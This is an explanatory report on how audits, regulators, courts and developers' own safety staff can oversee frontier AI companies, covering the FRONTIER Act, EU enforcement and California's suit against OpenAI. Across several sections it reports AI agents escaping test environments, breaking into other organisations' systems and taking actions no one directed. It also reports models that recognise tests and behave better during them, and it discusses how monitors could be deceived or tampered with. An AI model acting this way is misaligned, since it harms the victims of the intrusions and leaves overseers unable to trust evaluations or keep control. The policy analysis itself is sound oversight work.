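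The FRONTIER Act has not come to a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The current Congress ends in January 2027, and the bill will have to start again if it hasn't passed by then. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is already reworking it.

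OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer a federal law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on auditing and related matters, and SB 315 is one of its targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. If Congress passed either one before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

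### Four levels of assurance

A law can require an audit without specifying how thorough it must be. One auditor might spend three weeks asking Larch's model questions, while another spends two years inside the company. If both report finding no serious problem, a reader could easily give the two reports the same weight.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates from January 2026.

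| Level | Length and evidence | What the auditor could conclude | What she could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box tests, some documents and the company's own statements | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
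| 2, moderate | Months. Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years. White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
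| 4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss fraud. Suppose Larch made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped its own procedure in two of them. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two. At the third level, she would see all 40 as they happened. Even that might not be enough if Larch kept the two bad decisions out of its records. She would then need the fourth level's independent evidence, such as proof of what Larch's computers had been doing.

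Higher levels also cover more of the company. A first-level audit might correctly find that Larch's public chatbot is safe while a more powerful internal model runs with no monitor. The finding can also become outdated quickly, for example if Larch gives the chatbot a new tool the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend yearly checks of things that change slowly (such as how a company makes decisions), extra reviews after a release or an incident, and automated monitoring of the rest.

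They recommend the first level for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. The third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but only with large investments soon. The fourth might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, because each government would expect the other to try to evade it.

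METR's work inside Anthropic probably comes closest to the second level. METR's staff have much of the internal access that level requires, but Anthropic keeps the design of its models off limits, which rules out the third level.

SB 315 doesn't specify an audit level. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for advanced AI. Larch could therefore try to satisfy the act with something close to a first-level audit for $500,000. A second-level audit would cost at least $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the act covers, so Larch could afford it but would have little legal reason to pay the difference. The maximum fine for a first failure to get any audit is also $1 million.

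### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Long-standing federal guidance has treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might sue under other laws.

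Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that their recruiters had enough say to exempt them, or ignored the law. Outsiders couldn't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". An employer with a poor result also had reason not to publish it, since fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation and a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone sue for far more.

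The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. They also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and the helpline misrouted 75% of them.

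SB 315 avoids the worst of these problems. Only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under it, so people would notice if Larch published no audit. Larch also can't claim that a model trained with 10²⁷ operations is too small to count. But enforcement could still fail in Illinois, as it did when the city failed to find violations, because only the attorney general can seek SB 315's penalties for skipping an audit or breaking a framework. Rejected job candidates could at least sue under other laws, whereas SB 315 gives the public no right to sue.

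### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has much stronger enforcement. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the act.

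For each duty, the auditor reaches a positive conclusion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to write a public plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors generally found that the platforms met most of their duties, but several companies received a negative overall opinion. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, which left some of the most disputed questions unanswered. Companies commonly responded by promising to fix specific faults and disputing some of the criticism. Because the audits are yearly, the next auditor can check whether companies kept those promises, which is an advantage over a single investigation.

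The audits were most useful for checking clear-cut duties, such as publishing an archive of advertisements. They were less useful on the act's broadest duty, which requires platforms to reduce risks to elections, children and public health through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, terms the act doesn't define. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to assess its compliance. Auditors can reject these benchmarks but have few established alternatives. So even when legislators require an audit, the company can still be judged largely by its own standard.

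The Commission has not relied on the audits to find violations. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits came out. The audits may still have led companies to fix problems that the Commission would never have pursued, but nobody has measured how many.

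### Whether the government should set the standard

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking for mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

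The experience in New York and the EU supports setting shared minimum standards. Without a minimum to apply, an auditor can publish a bad result that changes nothing. Auditors given a vague standard tend to fall back on the company's own standard. A shared minimum would also protect careful developers, since a rival could no longer save two months by promising less. Anthropic cited this kind of competition as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

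The main argument against government standards is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers. Some models recognise tests and behave better during them, so a legal limit on misbehaviour in a fixed set of tests could reward the models that are best at recognising them. Changing a law can take years, while a developer may change its product every week. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, warn that it could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A bad standard may even be worse than none if customers are told that a dangerous model has passed.

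This is a strong argument against fixing a single test or danger score in a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring good practices that some developers already follow. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that combined the good practices in existing safety frameworks would score well above the best existing framework. Regulators could require many of those practices without waiting for new science. They could also require developers to keep logs of every agent, record when anyone switches off a monitor, and investigate an escape within a set time, all of which an auditor can check today.

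The FRONTIER Act is designed to keep standards adaptable. The under secretary would review the minimum requirements at least once a year, and each licensed organisation would propose its own methods for judging a developer. An organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Auditors could try different approaches, but because developers would choose their auditors, the under secretary would have to refuse or remove lenient auditors.

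The bill's definition of adequate protection is also looser than it first appears, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larch's model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Larch and its customers would get most of the benefits, while the damage could fall on people who never used the model. The 2% is also a guess, and the model would fail if the estimate were 7%.

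The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements and adequacy assessments depend on a government office that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the work the office would have to do, including licensing auditors, defining when a model has changed substantially and reviewing every incident report. The bill gives the office 180 days to write the main rules. If the office missed that deadline, the yearly compliance audits would still begin a year after the bill became law, but auditors would have only the developers' own frameworks to check. The adequacy assessments would have to wait, because the largest developers don't need one until a year after the office licenses the first organisation able to do it.

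## Compelling change through regulators and courts

The European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and US state attorneys general already have powers they can use against an AI developer without its agreement.

Larch, the invented developer, can ignore an auditor who says its monitors are too weak, but it would be in contempt of court if it ignored a judge's order to improve them.

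| Power | What the developer has to do | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Hand over documents or give testimony | Officials can fine it or ask a court to enforce the demand |
| Compelled access | Let officials or their experts test the model | Officials can fine it |
| Order to change or withdraw a model | Repair a safeguard, limit who can use the model or stop selling it | It risks fines and losing the market |
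| Fine | Pay for a violation | Officials can collect the money through the courts |
| Injunction | Do, or stop doing, what a judge specifies | The judge can punish it for contempt |
| Condition on an approval | Accept a rule in return for permission | It doesn't get the permission |

Demands for information and compelled access do not change Larch's model, but they can give officials the evidence they need before using the other powers.

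### From an information request to a fine in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission most of these powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

The office usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

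If the answers aren't enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access it can demand, including to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. Its testers can also inspect and alter the model's state while they use it. They can have every kind of access that the developer's employees have, and more if they need it. None of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI or Anthropic has that much access.

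The Commission can tell the developer to switch off logs that would show what the testers did. Without those logs, the developer would not know which tests to train its next model to pass.

The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. It considers whether they share owners, staff or money with the developer, and whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one, so it can't pick a lenient evaluator. However, METR, Apollo and Transluce have all had agreements with developers, which could count against them, and few other organisations have their experience.

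After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. In an emergency, before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can block a model on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

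Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it the preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose the fine, which the developer can then challenge in court.

### How far the Commission has gone

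The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq dates them to the 29th. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

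OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified. Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has not named the companies but has confirmed the topics, which include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

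By early December, the Commission was not publicly known to have gone further than requesting information under these powers. Its spokesman says the requests have already forced companies to supply information, but he declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. No public evidence shows that a developer has changed a safeguard in response.

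Even so, the Commission is in a stronger position than it was in the spring, because it can now order access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

She may not be able to order it for the incidents that worry her most, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

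The exemption's wording favours the critics, but the facts of the Hugging Face attack may help the Commission. OpenAI says the agents used a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If GPT-5.6 was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the exemption covered all the testing.

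The Commission can also use the Digital Services Act, which covers services that people already use. On 31 August it classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because the chatbot had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) says OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, which include removing illegal content and protecting children. These duties could change how ChatGPT treats its users but would do little about an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

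### Whether a fine outweighs an early release

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €40 billion can release a model two months early by skipping safety tests that the AI Act requires. The model would raise turnover by 15%, or €6 billion a year, so the two extra months would bring in €1 billion.

The largest fine under the AI Act would be 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion. If the developer were certain to pay it, skipping the tests would lose €200 million. But the expected fine exceeds the €1 billion gain from early release only if the chance of paying it is above 83%. At 50%, the expected fine is €600 million, so early release is still profitable. It is also profitable if the Commission is certain to act but imposes only half the maximum.

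The new model would earn $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty per violation, in less than two hours. California's attorney general would have to prove roughly a thousand violations for the fines to cancel the gain.

Unlike a fine, keeping the model off the EU market would protect Europeans from the first day, even if the chief executive thought the block was cheap. If a quarter of the model's sales would come from the EU, the block would cost the developer €125 million a month, and almost ten months would pass before it cost as much as the maximum fine. The block would not protect people elsewhere, and the developer could still use the model internally.

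These calculations leave out the damage to a developer's reputation, which might matter more to a company that sells to banks and governments. They also assume that the chief executive would break the law if the gain exceeded the expected fine. Many executives would obey a clear order without weighing the two, so the size of the fine matters most where the law is vague and a lawyer can tell them they will probably win.

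### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 asks a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. The first of its two claims relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California says that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To win on this point, the state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI's executives knew they were false.

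The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that testing models unsafely does society too little good to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people who use the internet. The complaint's allegations go beyond Hugging Face and include OpenAI's models accessing non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

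OpenAI can answer that it was running these tests to find out how dangerous its models were. If a court order made the company's lawyers consider such tests too risky, everyone could end up knowing less about those dangers. This is a good reason for a judge to regulate where and how OpenAI runs its tests rather than ban them, but it doesn't justify running them on computers from which agents can reach the internet.

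According to Engadget, the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. It has also created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press. If that is true, an injunction might change little at first. It would mainly prevent OpenAI from dropping these measures when they became inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

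The order's effect would depend heavily on its wording. If the judge required "adequate" monitoring, OpenAI would largely decide what that meant. The judge could instead make OpenAI's own 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms compulsory, and an inspector could check the logs to see whether staff had followed it.

The penalties are harder to predict. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. But when a company misleads the public, California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. If the court did that here and found that a million customers were misled, the total would be $5 billion.

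The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. In principle, this removes the reason for breaking the law. But a test earns no money by itself, so the state would have to show how much of OpenAI's later revenue came from testing unsafely.

OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some basis. Google and Anthropic have reported that their models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An injunction would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could go on testing more cheaply, though they might still adopt the safeguards it required to avoid being sued next.

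No court has ruled on either claim. Nuisance cases can be slow. In 2000, California cities and counties began suing paint makers over lead in homes, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. A judge can issue a temporary injunction much sooner, but the state would first have to convince her that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm.

California is one of several governments suing OpenAI. Eight states sued in October over how ChatGPT treats children and vulnerable adults. Florida had sued in June, naming Sam Altman personally and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Personal liability could change executives' incentives by putting their own money at risk, not only the company's.

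### The federal investigation

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). The FTC wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies. These would let its lawyers compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

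On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the same day. It warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and lead to changes in its models' design. Investors now have a reason to ask about Anthropic's safeguards even if they don't care about safety. By early November, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law or set a public date for the testimony.

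The investigation also covers METR, which both developers had used to study incidents. Officials may therefore be able to obtain from an evaluator evidence that a developer has not published. That would help the FTC but could also make developers more careful about what they show evaluators, since an evaluator's notes might end up in a court case.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. But it can negotiate or impose an order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. An order could matter more than the original case because it would turn a vague duty into specific ones that carry penalties.

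The FTC also has to understand what went wrong. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies should answer for harm their chatbots cause. He also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems had followed instructions rather than acted on their own. OpenAI describes agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times. Both descriptions could be partly right, since an agent can pursue its assigned goal by a method nobody wanted. But if the FTC looks only for a bad instruction, it may overlook a test environment that failed to contain the agent.

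### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training on that data and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Altman said at the time that he thought the company was following all privacy laws, so the order worked without persuading him.

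In April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do before it could restore the service. OpenAI restored it on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. OpenAI almost certainly made these changes when it did because of the order, since they came within a month and matched the authority's demands.

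Some of OpenAI's changes did more than others. The form gave people a right they could use. The age question met the immediate demand, but a ten-year-old could get past it by clicking a button. OpenAI also didn't have to remove Italians' data from the models it had already trained, which would have been far harder and more expensive than the changes it made.

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, twenty months after the service returned. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. OpenAI made the changes of April 2023 because it was losing access to users in Italy every day, not because of this later fine.

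### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Officials have even more influence when a developer needs their approval. OpenAI began as a charity, registered in Delaware and based in California, and both states' attorneys general have a duty to protect charitable assets. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the non-profit's control of the business. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI from diverting its charitable assets.

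In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. But it had not accepted its critics' argument. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions".

That September, after reports linking chatbots to suicides, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board. They reminded it that the restructuring was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

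The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions. The non-profit had to keep the power to appoint the business's directors. On safety and security, those directors had to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The non-profit's safety committee had to be able to require safeguards and halt a release. Bonta signed a binding agreement containing these commitments.

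The attorneys general could get this much because OpenAI badly wanted the deal. Its investor SoftBank could have cut a planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A safety committee was a small concession by comparison, especially as OpenAI already had one.

The conditions clearly changed who holds power at OpenAI, but their effect on how it treats its models is less clear. Nine months after the agreement, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The committee's authority to stop a release was of little use because the model was already dangerous before release. The committee's members also sit on OpenAI's board, so using that authority still depends on insiders, though an evaluator like Transluce can at least appeal to them.

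Once Bonta had approved the deal, he could no longer threaten to refuse it. When he wanted further changes in 2026, he had to open an investigation and then sue on other grounds.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. Within days, officials in several countries demanded action.

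On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California opened one on 14 January. The same day as California's announcement, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

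Musk had accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, so he probably changed the product under pressure rather than because they had convinced him. It is hard to tell whose pressure mattered, because the public, the press and several governments were all demanding the same thing in the same week. But the two blocks immediately cut off access to the product, and both countries restored it after the company promised better safeguards.

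Grok did not consistently follow the new rule that X had announced. Reuters reporters who tested it afterward found that it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when the reporters said the person shown had not consented. Regulators therefore need to repeat the test after a company says it has complied, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face analysis. The Commission's investigation of Grok, which began in January under the Digital Services Act, was still open at the end of August.

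### What holds regulators back

Most of what officials know about incidents comes from developers. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their incidents before announcing them. California's count of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. If Larch's monitors miss an escape, Larch can't report it, and officials won't know to ask about it.

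The Commission has tried to reduce this dependence. It can interview a developer's staff during an investigation, and it has created a tool for employees to report violations confidentially. An engineer who failed to get her managers' attention, like those who noticed the agents' message board at OpenAI, could use it to alert someone with the power to demand the logs. The process still depends on an insider, but she doesn't need any authority within the company.

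Someone then has to read the logs. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and they also handle copyright, labels on AI-generated content and the rest of the Act. In the summer the Commission announced 38 additional staff (Associated Press, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 people worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If 40 people were split equally among eight developers, each developer would get five, fewer than the six METR has inside Anthropic. Outside experts could help, though the Commission has to find some without close ties to the companies.

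A foreign government can also hinder a regulator's testing. The EU took months to test Mythos after the United States imposed export controls, and an EU official said this could happen again. Brussels might order Larch to provide a model while Washington orders it not to. If Larch withheld the model, the Commission could still keep it out of Europe but couldn't find out what it can do.

Political pressure may discourage officials from using powers they clearly have. When the EU fined Google €890 million in July under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". They feared that a timid first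 few months would set the pattern for years.

California has a financial reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that he is independent, but legislators choosing between a strict law and a mild one will be aware that the state's tax revenue depends partly on the AI industry.

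New officials can also undo what their predecessors did. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. A year later, the FTC's new leaders cancelled the order because the Trump administration wanted fewer burdens on AI. An injunction is harder to undo because a judge has to agree.

Congress could weaken the states by overriding their AI laws, and both versions of the FRONTIER Act would do so to different degrees. Bonta's lawsuit might survive either version, because it relies on laws that apply to every business. A federal law would need broad wording to stop a state from suing an AI company for deceiving the public.

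Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make it uncertain whether new laws will pass. Several bills would let federal officials stop a model in an emergency. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Unlike the EU's powers, this would cover a model that no customer had ever used.

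### When the threat of action is enough

Sometimes the threat of a court order is enough to change what a developer does. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend the practice, and in September it made the commitment permanent without a ruling. This is a rare case of an official changing what a developer trains on. The authority had a specific demand and was already in court, and X could meet the demand without giving up Grok.

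Bonta may have had a similar effect in September 2025, when OpenAI still needed his approval for its restructuring. He said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done about children's safety after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But OpenAI also faced the lawsuit and bad publicity, so his threat was at most one of several reasons it acted.

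An official's threat works best when her demand costs the company little and the company wants something valuable from her soon. Suppose Larch wants to buy a rival in a deal worth $500 million to it, and an official who can block the purchase asks for a $20 million improvement to Larch's monitors. Even a 5% chance that she blocks the deal would cost Larch $25 million on average, so it improves the monitors. If she asked Larch to abandon a model worth $600 million, it would give up the purchase instead.

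Legal pressure works badly when a company thinks it can comply in form only. Threatening to sue gets little out of a company if officials can't tell what is missing from its answers. In August 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. California then served a subpoena, which the state says produced little new information. In November, California decided to have a judge settle the dispute.

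## Working with the developer's own safety staff

California's subpoena might have produced more if an OpenAI employee had told the state which records to ask for. Outsiders can sometimes make a company act but don't know where to look, so it helps to hear from safety staff, who often know where the worrying logs are but can't make anyone act on them.

Outside auditors and a developer's safety staff could be substitutes, or they could strengthen each other. If a developer with a good safety team would make the same decisions without auditors, people who worry about AI might do more good by joining the company than by examining it from outside. If the two groups strengthen each other, a safety team achieves less without outside scrutiny, and auditors achieve less when the staff won't talk to them.

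### What each side can do for the other

An employee can save an outsider a long search. In the earlier example, an evaluator who checked 20,000 of Larch's 2 million sessions had about a 10% chance of finding any of the model's ten attempts at subversion. Now suppose an engineer, without having to convince Larch's executives of anything, tells her that all ten happened in a single week, when Larch's staff ran 40,000 sessions. If she reads 20,000 sessions from that week, her chance rises to 99.9%.

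Outside requirements help the safety staff in return. Suppose a launch manager wants to skip three weeks of testing. Without a law, Larch's head of testing has to convince him that the model might be dangerous. Under SB 53, she can tell him that skipping tests Larch has promised to run would be illegal, and Larch's lawyers will probably take her side. Outside requirements can also get her a budget. If auditors will ask for logs that Larch doesn't keep, the finance department can see why it should pay for keeping them, without having a view on AI risk.

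Staff can also use the prospect of outside criticism. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, so an Anthropic employee who thinks a new draft claims too much can point out that METR will probably notice. This may improve only the wording, though, and a cautious lawyer might prefer a vaguer claim to a more accurate one.

Employees with scarce skills can also threaten to leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

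Staff don't always use this power to make their employer more cautious. When OpenAI's board, the only body with authority over the chief executive, fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. The employees prevailed, and Altman returned within days.

### Evidence from equal-opportunity programmes

A 2006 study of American employers, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, gives some idea of how outside rules and inside staff work together. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They used the staff counts that employers file with the federal government and a survey of each workplace's diversity measures to study which measures led to more white women, Black women and Black men in management.

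Diversity training and rating managers on diversity did the least to diversify management. An employer could cite either as evidence of good intentions while its management stayed much the same. The broadest gains came where employers made someone responsible for results, for example by appointing specialist staff or a committee. Training and mentoring also worked better in those workplaces.

Some programmes had stronger effects at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules. These employers typically put a manager in charge of compliance, which suggests the outside rule and the inside manager strengthened each other. But employers chose their own programmes, so those that appointed specialists may simply have been more committed. Officials could count the managers at each workplace every year, but AI has no equally simple measure of whether a safety team is succeeding.

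### Why safety staff may have little influence

A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's staff can't talk to outsiders about most details of their work. The commenter thinks this isolation, together with enormous financial incentives, pushes them toward convenient beliefs, such as that rapid AI progress is inevitable. This is one critic's opinion, but if it's right, a confidentiality waiver would let staff speak more freely without solving the whole problem, because employees who have come to share their employer's view would have nothing to report.

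Money can keep people quiet more directly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Journalists therefore helped an insider speak freely, though anyone who had already signed quietly would have attracted no coverage.

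A safety team can also improve a company's reputation without having much power. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after about a year, around the time Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, left the company. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

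Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Its four members were Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). Altman was therefore helping to write the advice on his own company's safety. He left the committee that September.

Outsiders can test whether such a committee has any influence by asking what happened to its advice. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the agents' breaches, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of its recommendations. A committee may be ineffective if it has never made an unwelcome recommendation, and it needs outside help if the company keeps rejecting its advice.

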